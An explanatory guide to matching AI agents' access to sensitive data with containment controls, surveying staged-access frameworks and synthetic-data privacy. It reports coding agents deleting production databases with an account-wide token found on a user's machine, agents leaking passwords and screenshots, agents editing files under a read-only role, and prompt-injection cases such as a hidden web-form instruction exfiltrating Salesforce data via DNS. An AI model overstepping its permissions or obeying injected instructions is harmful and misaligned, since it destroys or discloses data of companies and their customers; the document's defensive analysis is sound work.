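# When to give AI agents access to sensitive data: matching each grant to the safeguards in place

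## Agents, sensitive data and containment

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to repair software, analyse sales and answer customers, and agents do these jobs better with the company's real data. Much of that data is sensitive, including names and addresses, payment histories, and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder use a system). An access grant is a decision to let an agent reach a class of data or use a class of credential. People sometimes make that decision without noticing, for instance by leaving a key in a folder that the agent can read.

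### How data moves through an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. After a request, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

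Suppose a manager asks an agent why refunds rose in March. The agent writes a database query, which may contain a customer's email address. The database returns rows, and the harness copies them into the prompt. The agent may pass some of those values to another tool, such as a charting service, or write them to a memory file that a later session will read. The harness, the database and the charting service may each keep logs. The final answer could be one percentage with no personal data in it, so *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) treats privacy as a property of the whole run, not just the answer.

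The company that runs the model also sees the data. The harness resends the growing prompt every round, so a row that the agent read early in the task goes to the model provider repeatedly until the task ends or the harness condenses the history. Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of how providers handle what they receive, in which Dragos, a security company, planted fake secrets in about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The secrets included keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any login with one of them would reveal which prompt somebody had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

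At least three providers had suffered breaches, and Moore also found providers ignoring zero-retention settings. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, dropped three of them, as Constantin reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026). It also withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 provider endpoints. The number of breached providers may be higher, because the method detects a theft only when the thief tries a planted key. It would not detect the theft of a customer's address from the same prompt.

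### Three access grants

A snapshot, which is a copy of a database as it stood at one moment, is the most contained of the three grants. A developer might ask an agent to test a change to the structure of the orders table before release. Invented rows seldom include the old irregularities that break such a change, like a missing postcode or a duplicate account, so the developer gives the agent a copy of the real table. The agent can damage the copy without disrupting the business, but the copy contains the same personal data as the original.

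Other tasks require a credential. An agent publishing a new version of a web application, for example, needs a token that the hosting company will accept. The grant then covers everything the token allows, however small the task. Railway, a cloud hosting company, issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token screen did not make the right choice obvious.

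The third grant is access to live customer records. When a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, for example, a support agent has to look up the order, check the address and issue a refund. The agent must read the current record rather than last week's copy, and usually change it, while handling text that a stranger wrote.

A company that means to give an agent one kind of access can easily give it two. A token for the production database also gives access to the live records in it, and a snapshot may contain working credentials in one of its tables.

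### Disclosure, alteration and loss

Under European data protection law, a personal data breach is a security incident that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, according to the European Data Protection Board's page *Personal data breaches*. The Board's guidelines, which ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* quotes, sort breaches into those of confidentiality (somebody sees data they should not see), integrity (the data becomes wrong) and availability (the data becomes unavailable). These categories also fit harms to data that is not personal, such as source code or prices.

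Data loss gets the most attention and is often the easiest harm to repair. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, and appeared to delete its backups too. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, which hosted the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But in Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. The backups had only looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's API now delays every deletion by 48 hours so that the customer can undo it.

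A similar accident happened at DataTalks.Club, which runs an online course platform. Its owner, Grigorev, was using a Claude Code agent that deleted the production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Both recoveries were still disruptive, and a day without a database can seriously harm a small company. But they were possible because the agent had not destroyed every copy of the data.

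Changes to data are harder to undo than they look. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a wrong value in one column may go unnoticed for months while each new backup copies it. By the time somebody finds it, the table also holds months of legitimate changes that restoring an older backup would erase. Undoing the error then depends on a record of who changed what, and when.

Restoring from a backup cannot undo a disclosure. Revoking a leaked credential stops further use of it but does not bring back records that somebody has already copied, and a company cannot revoke a customer's medical history or home address. The EDPB lists loss of control over personal data as a harm in its own right, alongside identity theft and financial loss.

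AI agents can leak sensitive data without an attacker being involved. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, and that some of them showed customer records. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that failed to find a configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the machine's variables and leaked live passwords. The owner of those passwords can replace them. The firms in Corvin's report can take the screenshots down, but they cannot know who has already saved copies.

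This difference affects when safeguards are needed. Backups, undo windows and change logs help after an accident, so a company that has tested them can tolerate some mistakes by its agents. They do nothing against disclosure, and a backup is one more copy to protect. Safeguards against disclosure have to work before the agent sees the first record.

### Containment controls and instructions

A containment control is a safeguard outside the model that limits what the agent can reach, send or change, whatever the model outputs. Examples include a read-only database account and a network rule that blocks traffic to all but a few listed addresses. An instruction, by contrast, is text in the prompt, such as "never delete production data", and works only when the model follows it.

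After the PocketOS deletion, the agent said it had violated every principle it was given, a statement that gave Live Science its headline. Such a confession is model output produced after the event, and is weak evidence of why the agent acted. How the deletion happened is much clearer. By Abdelwahab's account, the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine while working on something unrelated. The token covered the entire account, the widest scope that Railway offers, and Railway's interface carried out the command as it would have for any deployment script. With a token for a different environment, the same command would have failed, even with the same model and prompt. Grigorev seems to have drawn this conclusion too. TechRepublic notes that he added extra backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection in his cloud configuration, but changed nothing about the agent.

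Instructions are still worth writing. They take very little effort, make ordinary mistakes rarer, and can express distinctions that no permission system covers, such as which complaints deserve a refund. But they cannot enforce a limit when the model makes a mistake.

A containment control restricts only the tools it covers. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's code. The harness also describes the sandbox's rules in the prompt, but that description is only an instruction to the model, while the sandbox enforces the rules. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. A company could therefore have a sound sandbox and still have an agent that reaches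 the customer database without restriction through an added tool.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

An attacker can also make an agent go wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that instructions and content reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. An email to a personal assistant might contain an instruction to forward the owner's password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them, and the assistant might comply.

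Developers have partial defences. In Codex, for example, each item in the initial prompt carries a role, and system and developer messages rank above the user's, but the ranking works only if the model follows it. Vendors also sell filters that detect injected text. Willison objects that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can rephrase and try again. Researchers are no longer the only attackers. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals have begun to develop injection tools for use against agents.

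If a company cannot count on the model to reject an injected instruction, it can still arrange matters so that obeying one yields nothing to steal. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

If an agent can access sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can send information outside the system, an attacker can plant an instruction in that content that gets the agent to fetch the data and send it to the attacker.

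Salesforce sells AI agents, called Agentforce, that work inside a company's customer database. Many of its clients also have a public web form for prospective buyers, and the entries go into the same database. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that researchers at the security firm Zenity hid instructions in such a form. When an agent later processed the entry during normal work, the hidden text could direct it to look up company names and deal sizes and send them out through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. The attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything.

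This theft required all three capabilities. If the agent that read the form entries had been unable to query customer accounts, it would have had nothing to send. If it had worked only on records written by employees, the attacker could not have reached it. And if it had been unable to send data outside Salesforce, the deal sizes would have stayed there even if the agent had followed all of the attacker's instructions. Salesforce chose the last of these fixes and closed the gap in its link filter on 18 August. Willison had already observed that vendors almost always fix such flaws this way, by blocking the route by which data leaves.

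It is hard to find every way data can leave an agent's environment, because some depend on actions that look harmless. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email without approval as long as the message went to the user's own inbox. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) notes that these messages could contain images from outside websites, and that opening a message sent a request to the website. That request could include a download link for the user's files. The data therefore left when the user opened the email, after the agent had finished.

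The trifecta also describes only one route to harm. The agents that published screenshots of customer records did so without any injected instruction. An injected instruction to delete or falsify records can also do harm without sending any data out. Meta's later "Agents Rule of Two" covers this case by counting the ability to change things alongside the ability to send them. An agent with a snapshot and no network connection poses a different problem from one that holds a hosting token, and a support agent with live records may combine private data, strangers' messages and an outgoing mailbox from its first day. The safeguards that must work before access is granted should therefore be decided for each grant.

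## Published schemes for widening access in stages

Several published schemes widen what an agent may do as safeguards and experience build up. Six national cyber agencies base theirs on the risk of the task; the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, on the agent's record; AWS (Amazon's cloud business) on how independently the agent acts; and Meta on which risky capabilities the agent combines. None uses the sensitivity of the data as its main scale, so a company deciding whether to grant a snapshot, a token or live records has to work out for itself where each grant fits in a scheme.

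### Low-risk tasks first

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. Its introduction gives the strictest advice of the four schemes. Organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this excludes most work on customer data, since even the manager's question about refunds in March can involve the agent reading rows of personal data.

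A later section, "Progressive deployment", seems to conflict with the earlier advice. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, each with more access and autonomy than the last. Operators evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to widen its scope and when to revoke access after a failure.

The rest of the document suggests that agents should start with low-risk tasks and may later move beyond them, although the two passages could also be read as letting access grow only within non-sensitive work. In the conclusion, the agencies recommend low-risk tasks as a starting point and urge caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They also recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records and just-in-time credentials for privileged actions, which would be pointless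 if agents never had access to such records or privileges. They also want a mechanism that stops an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself, which leaves that decision to people.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give no test for deciding when to widen access. Progressive deployment depends on evaluation, but elsewhere in their guidance the agencies write that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. An organisation that follows the guidance closely therefore has good reasons to widen access slowly but cannot tell when it has waited long enough.

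Appendix A is more concrete. It lists prerequisites for introducing any agent, including:

- permissions limited to the exact resources, operations and times that the task needs
- credentials that expire when the job is complete, in place of long-lived secrets
- infrastructure in a secure sandbox, with encryption and rate limits
- an incident response plan that the organisation tests regularly

The long-lived, account-wide token in the PocketOS deletion would have failed the first two items. But the list is the same for an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads medical files. It also has no item on where data may be sent, though in the main text the agencies recommend data loss prevention tuned to agents and human approval for outgoing network traffic.

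The Australian Government sets a stricter rule for its own agencies in the agent addendum to its AI technical standard. Before moving a system beyond early design or experiments, an agency must confirm the quality, governance and security of the data and assess it as fit for the system's level of autonomy. The level of autonomy determines how demanding these checks are.

### Levels that an agent earns

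The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, gives numbers in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) where the six agencies give none. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework's introduction, runs a company that sells help with adopting it, though the specification is open.

The framework gives agents job titles. An Intern reads data and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works independently in an approved domain and passes on only the unusual cases. An agent moves up by passing five gates, which are conditions for the next grant: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. The business gate requires success metrics and a baseline, and from Senior upwards also a calculation of the return on investment. The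 incident gate requires a record free of critical incidents at the current level, and from Senior upwards also a completed root-cause analysis and verified fixes. The other three gates tighten as well:

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Availability | Security validation | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | none set | over 99% | vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | technical owner, business owner |
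| Senior | 4 weeks | over 95% | over 99.5% | also penetration testing | also the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | over 99% | over 99.9% | also adversarial testing | also the risk committee |

An agent can first use credentials at Senior level, which it reaches after six weeks at the earliest. Issuing refunds within a limit is also Senior work, while drafting replies to customers is Junior work. A program usually needs a credential to read a company's database, so the rule works only if something other than the agent holds that credential at the lower levels.

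An agent needs at least fourteen weeks to reach Principal, and it can be demoted. RuleMesh, a company that sells compliance software, summarises the full specification in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026). A critical incident sends the agent back to Intern, three minor incidents in an evaluation period move it down a level, and a change of the underlying model restarts the evaluation from the beginning. Because a quarter is shorter than fourteen weeks, a company that changes models every quarter would never have an agent at Principal.

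The accuracy figure for Senior is less reliable than it looks, because the Cloud Security Alliance measures a Junior agent's accuracy by the share of its recommendations that people accept. The Alliance also names approval fatigue as a main risk at the Junior level, and a tired reviewer who approves everything gives the agent a perfect score. In the framework's one case, staff on a healthcare IT team approved more than 95% of an agent's proposals without changes. That figure has the same weakness unless the staff checked each proposal properly.

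The framework also sets an order for building the controls, one a week: identity, data governance, behavioural monitoring, segmentation (limits on what the agent can reach) and incident response. Incident response includes a kill switch that ends the agent's session within a second. But the target for putting the basic controls for Intern and Junior agents into production is two to three weeks, before segmentation is due in week four. Those basic controls do include simple lists of permitted resources and an automatic halt after repeated failures. A company with confidential data would still do better to finish segmentation before it connects the data.

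### What an Intern can already read

The Cloud Security Alliance rates Intern agents as the lowest risk, with damage "limited to information disclosure, incorrect analysis, or resource consumption". Intern agents may read data from any authorised source, and the Alliance suggests using them for tasks such as analysing customer sentiment and summarising documents.

This ranking works well for harm from actions, because an agent cannot delete a database or pay a refund twice until it has permission to write to the database or pay refunds. Each promotion lets the agent take more actions. During the wait before a promotion, people can see how the agent's suggestions would have turned out, and its mistakes are bad advice that someone can reject.

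With confidential data, however, an Intern that reads the whole customer table can leak as much as a Principal that reads it, and nobody can call back the copies. The five gates apply only to promotion, so the agent passes none of them before its first read. Adversarial testing is required only for promotion to Principal, by which time the agent may have been reading the data for fourteen weeks. The two weeks of observation are also a poor check for leaks, because people review the agent's reports, and data can leave by a route that never appears in them. An agent that leaks customer records is demoted to Intern, but it may still read those records unless the company also withdraws its access to the source.

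The framework forbids Interns to send communications or trigger workflows, which would block the obvious ways for data to leave. But a designer could easily overlook the routes that data took in the Agentforce case, an address lookup, and in the Copilot Cowork case, an image in a message. A read-only role also has to be enforced. RuleMesh gave three coding agents a compliance check that it meant to be read-only, and two of them edited source files, according to *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does*.

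The framework's own data controls are the best answer to this criticism. They check the structure of inputs, defend against injection, protect personal and health data, validate outputs, and track where data came from. According to RuleMesh's summary, personal data must be protected at every level, including Intern. If software masks names and addresses before the agent reads a record, a leak exposes much less, and "lowest risk" becomes a fair description. The build order also puts this work in the second week, before monitoring.

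The reply depends on how well the masking works. For the basic set of controls, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends pattern matching for "obvious" personal data. Pattern matching can find an email address or a card number by its format, but it will not detect that a complaint about a daughter's missing insulin reveals a child's illness. The requirement can also be lenient in practice. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), a self-assessment of its toolkit for governing agents, lists the toolkit's pattern-only detection as a gap and marks the requirement as partly met, but still concludes that the toolkit meets every mandatory requirement for Senior agents. Injection defences also become mandatory only at Junior level and output validation only at Senior, so an Intern that reads customers' messages may have neither.

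The controls therefore address the criticism well for neatly formatted fields, but much less well for free text. A company could fix this by adding a stage before the framework's first level, with a security check and a sign-off for each data source before the agent reads it. The phrase "authorized sources" allows for this, since somebody has to authorise them, but the framework sets no conditions for doing so. The framework may still change. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) for open peer review, and the paper builds the framework into the Alliance's wider model for governing agents.

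### Agency and autonomy

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, separates agency from autonomy, which the Alliance's job titles combine. Agency covers which systems an agent can use, which operations it can perform and what it can modify. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. An agent that can perform many actions but needs approval for each has high agency and low autonomy.

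AWS sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each with the task of scheduling a meeting. In Scope 1, the agent searches two calendars for a free time, and a person makes the booking. In Scope 2, the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, the user asks the agent to arrange the meeting, and the agent books the best slot itself. In Scope 4, the agent books a Friday session without being asked, after finding in a meeting summary that six people agreed to it.

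AWS lists controls for each scope under six headings, including identity, logging, and the protection of data and memory. The controls become more extensive at higher scopes. For instance, logging goes from local activity records in Scope 1 to automated correlation of incidents in Scope 4. Scope 3 adds automatic kill switches. In a separate post, AWS argues that fixed controls outside the agent should determine what data the agent can reach. It presents the matrix as a way to decide how rigorous those controls should be, based on the agent's autonomy.

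The definitions allow agency and autonomy to vary separately, but the four scopes raise them together, from none to limited, high and full. An agent that reads every patient's file and changes nothing therefore falls in Scope 1, beside the calendar search. Scope 2 comes closest to restricting access to data, because its agents cannot "access sensitive resources without human authorization". But they may also run read-only queries on their own, and AWS does not explain when such a query counts as accessing a sensitive resource. Scope 1 has no comparable approval rule. A shorter AWS page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, does give more sensitive data, alongside greater agency, as a reason to protect an agent's memory more strongly. A company could extend that idea to the other five headings.

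AWS recommends starting in Scope 1 or 2 and advancing as confidence and security capabilities mature, with particular caution about Scope 4. It sets no waiting times or scores and leaves each company to set its own process for moving between scopes. The Cloud Security Alliance presents its promotion criteria as an extension of the AWS matrix to guide those moves. AWS also warns that the higher scopes still require human work. People approve fewer actions there but do more auditing and run more complex controls.

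According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, a newer scheme from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, pairs the type of agent with the maturity of the company's governance. At the first maturity level, staff run unofficial experiments without policies or guardrails.

### Limits on combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) has no levels for an agent to climb. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

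- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Meta's rule builds on the lethal trifecta and on a guideline that the Chromium browser project adopted in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes that guideline, which tells programmers to combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all of the rule's three properties may not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable form of validation.

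Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant sends requests to any website, so it runs in a sandboxed browser with no logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent changes production systems, so a filter screens what it reads according to who wrote it. An agent can also switch pairs within a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

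Under this rule, a company could give an agent access to production on its first day if the agent reads nothing a stranger might have written. Customer data rarely meets that condition, because customers wrote much of it. A delivery note or form entry in a snapshot can carry an injected instruction, as the Agentforce web form did, and filtering out the rows that customers wrote would remove many that the agent needs. An agent working on such a table therefore has the first two properties, so the company must either block changes and outgoing communication or have somebody supervise them.

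Meta's diagram of the rule originally labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule overall but objected to that label, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without that property can write and communicate only where nothing important to its user is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

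Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule consistent, but it relies on the company to recognise every system that matters. Ayzenberg also considers only the agent's user. Meta's research assistant fills in forms on other people's websites, and an injected instruction could make it send spam, a threat that Meta lists as outside the rule.

The other pairs have gaps too. The PocketOS deletion involved no known attacker and required only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, so the rule would have allowed it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. When an agent reads untrusted text and private data but cannot send anything, an injection can still put false information in its answer. A user who confirms a warning without reading it also defeats the approval step. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the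 principle of giving a system only the access its task needs. The rule is most useful for checking each proposed grant, alongside a scheme that sets the order of grants.

| Scheme | What it widens | What must come first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Access and autonomy, beginning with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | The prerequisites in Appendix A, then continuous evaluation without set thresholds | The organisation operating the agent, never the agent itself |
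| Cloud Security Alliance | The power to act, from reading and reporting to independent work | No promotion gate before the first read; five gates before each promotion | Technical and business owners, joined by the security team for Senior and the risk committee for Principal |
| AWS | Agency and autonomy together, through four scopes | The controls for the target scope under six headings, without set thresholds | The company, through a process it designs itself |
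| Meta | Nothing in stages; any two of three properties are open from the start | Removal of one property, or supervision if the task needs all three | The developer chooses the pair; a person or another reliable check validates actions that need all three |

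## Synthetic and masked data in place of real records

An agent cannot leak a record it has never read, and for many tasks a company can give it a substitute for the real customer data. The five main substitutes, from least to most revealing, are the database's structure without any rows, test rows written by hand, synthetic data (artificial records generated by a program to resemble real ones), masked data (real records with the identifying fields removed or replaced), and a small sample of real rows.

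Suppose an online shop has 100,000 customers. Customer 48213 is Anna Joensen, born on 29 February 1996. She is the shop's only customer in the Faroe Islands, and her delivery note reads "Leave it at the school, I teach the only cello class on the island."

| Substitute | What the agent sees of Anna's row |
|---|---|
| Schema only | The column names (customer number, name, email, birth date, country, delivery note) and their types |
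| Hand-written rows | Nothing. A developer has typed in "Jane Doe, 1 January 1990, United Kingdom, leave by the door" |
| Synthetic data | No row of hers, but possibly an invented customer in the Faroe Islands |
| Masked data | Customer 70356, "Clara Holm", born in 1996, Faroe Islands, with the delivery note intact because it contains no name |
| Small real sample | The entire row, if the sample includes it |

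### The schema alone

A schema lists a database's tables, their columns and the links between them. Database software can export it without any rows. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that a model needs only the schema to turn a question into a database query. An agent can therefore write the query for March refunds without seeing any refund records, and somebody else can run it on the real table. *GateLens* (2025) describes a car-industry agent that works this way: it sees schemas, and the code it writes runs on sensitive test data inside the company.

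Real values seem to add little to query writing. In *BASE-SQL* (2025), a model corrects its own draft queries using a schema with or without sample values. On BIRD, a benchmark of 95 databases with realistically messy contents, accuracy differed by at most about half a percentage point. The comparison covers only the correction step, so sample values might matter more for the first draft.

The schema can be sensitive too. Lahjouji and Colaco note that table and column names reveal what an organisation records about people, so a column for the stage of debt collection is informative even when empty. Hiding such terms lowers accuracy. *MaskSQL* (2025) replaces sensitive terms with abstract symbols before the text goes to an outside model, and 55.66% of its queries returned the right result on part of the BIRD benchmark. Two methods that gave GPT-4.1 the unmasked text reached 63.33% and 73.66%.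 MaskSQL still scored about five points higher than the best method that used only a small local model.

Schema-only access protects the rows only if query results never reach the model. An agent that runs its own queries can still read the whole customer table. *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) describes a setup in which the host creates an empty database from the approved schema, and the agent builds and tests its analysis there. The host then freezes the procedure and runs it on the real data, producing all reports and exports without calling a model. However, the agent never sees errors that only real data would trigger, unless somebody describes them.

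The frozen code also needs containment. *InData* (2025) warns that code written by a model that hasn't seen the data can still send that data to an outside service or corrupt it when the code runs. It proposes limiting the model to a fixed set of tools, which is safer but makes the model's task harder. On difficult questions under this restriction, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered 69.6% correctly, and a much smaller model answered 7.5% correctly.

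### Rows written by hand

A developer, or the agent itself, can fill the empty tables with invented customers. These rows are good for testing new features, page layouts and calculations with a known answer. They reveal nothing about real customers unless somebody copies a real case into them, which is tempting when a customer has just reported a bug.

Invented data includes only the irregularities its author thinks of. Dascalescu writes in *Skim-review is the new normal. Your data workflow has to catch up* that such data "rarely catches the bugs you actually ship". Dascalescu's employer, Xata, sells masked database copies and so has an interest in this argument, but independent research also points to bugs that ordinary test rows would miss. *Anonymizing Test Data in Android* (Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues, 2024) reports 19 bugs in 17 phone apps, each triggered only by particular inputs.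 Birday, a birthday app, crashed when the user entered 29 February, so a test would have exposed the bug with Anna's row but not with Jane Doe's.

A developer who remembers leap years can add that date in seconds. Other bugs in the collection are harder to foresee, such as an app that lost notes if the name of their list contained a slash. An agent can help by writing hundreds of deliberately odd test rows without exposing anyone's data. A team can also turn each bug it fixes into a permanent test row with an invented customer.

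### How a generator produces synthetic data

Synthetic data leaves the developer less to invent. A program called a generator reads the real table, estimates how its values are distributed, and draws new rows from that estimate. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested several kinds of generator in *Synthetic Data*. The simplest, IndHist, counts the values in each column and draws every column separately. If 4% of customers live in Norway, each new row has a 4% chance of listing Norway, whatever its other columns contain. BayNet also learns which columns depend on which, so it can draw the country first and then a delivery cost plausible for that country. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one producing rows and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Newer diffusion models learn to turn random noise into rows in small steps.

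Researchers who work with confidential government data have used synthetic files for years. According to *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019), they develop their code on the synthetic version and run it on the real data in a restricted environment. An agent can do the same when it builds a dashboard, drafts an analysis or tests how a page performs with 100,000 customers. In partially synthetic files, the generator replaces only the riskiest columns, and the real columns that remain may still identify people.

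Synthetic data is much less suitable for answering questions about the business. In Stadler and colleagues' hospital data, the average accommodation charge was between 9,000 and 11,000 dollars, but in BayNet's synthetic version it was between 218,000 and 232,000. The generator needs the range of each column, and the researchers had supplied ranges from a different year's records to protect the patients. An agent that used such a table to explain the March refunds could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

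### Why unusual people show through

Synthetic data can reveal information about Anna even though none of its rows is hers. The generator learned from her row and can produce customers in the Faroe Islands only because she is in the real table, so an invented Faroese customer is a clue that the shop has a real one. Vendors have presented the absence of real rows as proof of privacy, but it doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

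Researchers measure this kind of leak with a membership inference attack. The attacker receives the synthetic data and the full details of one person, and must decide whether that person's record was in the real data. The answer may be harmless for a shop's customers but not for an addiction clinic's patients. Researchers also treat the risk of membership inference as an upper bound on the risk that somebody reconstructs a record, so a low success rate is reassuring about that worse attack too.

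Stadler and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of this kind on tables, using Texas hospital records and US census data. They drew 1,000 records at random, added a chosen target record or left it out, and fitted a generator to the result. The attacker, trained beforehand on generators fitted with and without the target, then guessed whether the target had been included. The researchers calculated a "privacy gain", which is 1 if the synthetic data gives the attacker no advantage and 0 if it is as revealing as the real table.

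For five people chosen at random, the gain was close to 1. Five outliers, such as patients with very high charges, were much less protected. In the hospital data, one type of attack brought the average gain below 0.8 for four of the five, and for one of them CTGAN's output gave almost no protection, with a gain below 0.005. Who was exposed also depended on the generator and the attack, so a company could not have predicted whom its synthetic data would fail to protect.

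### Why the usual distance test fails

Testing a generator this way means fitting many extra copies of it. Companies often prefer a cheaper measure, distance to closest record (DCR). A program calculates how far each synthetic row is from the nearest real row in the training data, which is the data used to fit the generator. It then does the same for a holdout set of real rows that the generator never saw. The synthetic data passes if its closest rows, taken at the fifth percentile, are at least as far from the training data as the closest holdout rows:

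d₅%(synthetic, training) ≥ d₅%(holdout, training)

The distance test catches a generator that mostly copies real rows, but data that passes it can still be vulnerable to attack. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) fitted three generators to three datasets, produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations of generator and dataset. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test and two similar tests, yet the attacks still succeeded against many records.

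The researchers scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a dataset made with the person's record above one made without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Attacks on some records scored above 0.8. To check whether only the hand-picked outliers were vulnerable, the researchers attacked all 1,000 records in one combination, and 54 scored at least 0.8 and 200 at least 0.6. In the one combination where a noticeable share of datasets (12%) failed the distance test, the attacks worked equally well whether or not the researchers excluded those datasets. Datasets from two diffusion models also passed the test but still leaked information.

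For example, only one person in the census data has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. When CTGAN's training data included that person's record, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained the value, and when it didn't, none did, so the value reveals that the record was in the training data. The distance measure misses this because it adds up differences across all the columns, and one matching column hardly changes the total. The synthetic rows with that country were not the ones closest to the person's real row. Anna's country would reveal her record in the same way.

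The case for distance tests is that proper attacks can be impractical. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and could not train all the extra generators in time. The shop's job is much easier because it has one moderately sized table and can limit the attacks to its most exposed customers. *ReMIA* (2026) chooses such a target by sorting records by their average distance from their nearest neighbours and taking the most isolated one as the worst case. The shop could also merge rare values before fitting the generator, such as by putting the Faroe Islands under "other Europe". That would hide Anna's country, but it would not stop leaks from an unusual combination of common values.

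### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as fitting a generator and drawing a synthetic table. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here ε sets how much the probabilities may differ, and smaller values give more privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and is normally far below one divided by the number of records.

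Let D be the shop's table with Anna, D′ the table without her, and S the set of all synthetic tables that contain a Faroese customer. Take ε = 1 and δ = 0, so that e^ε is about 2.72. If 10% of the synthetic tables made without Anna contain a Faroese customer, then at most 27.2% of those made with her can contain one. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anna is a customer can become at most 73% sure that she is, because the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, and 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73.

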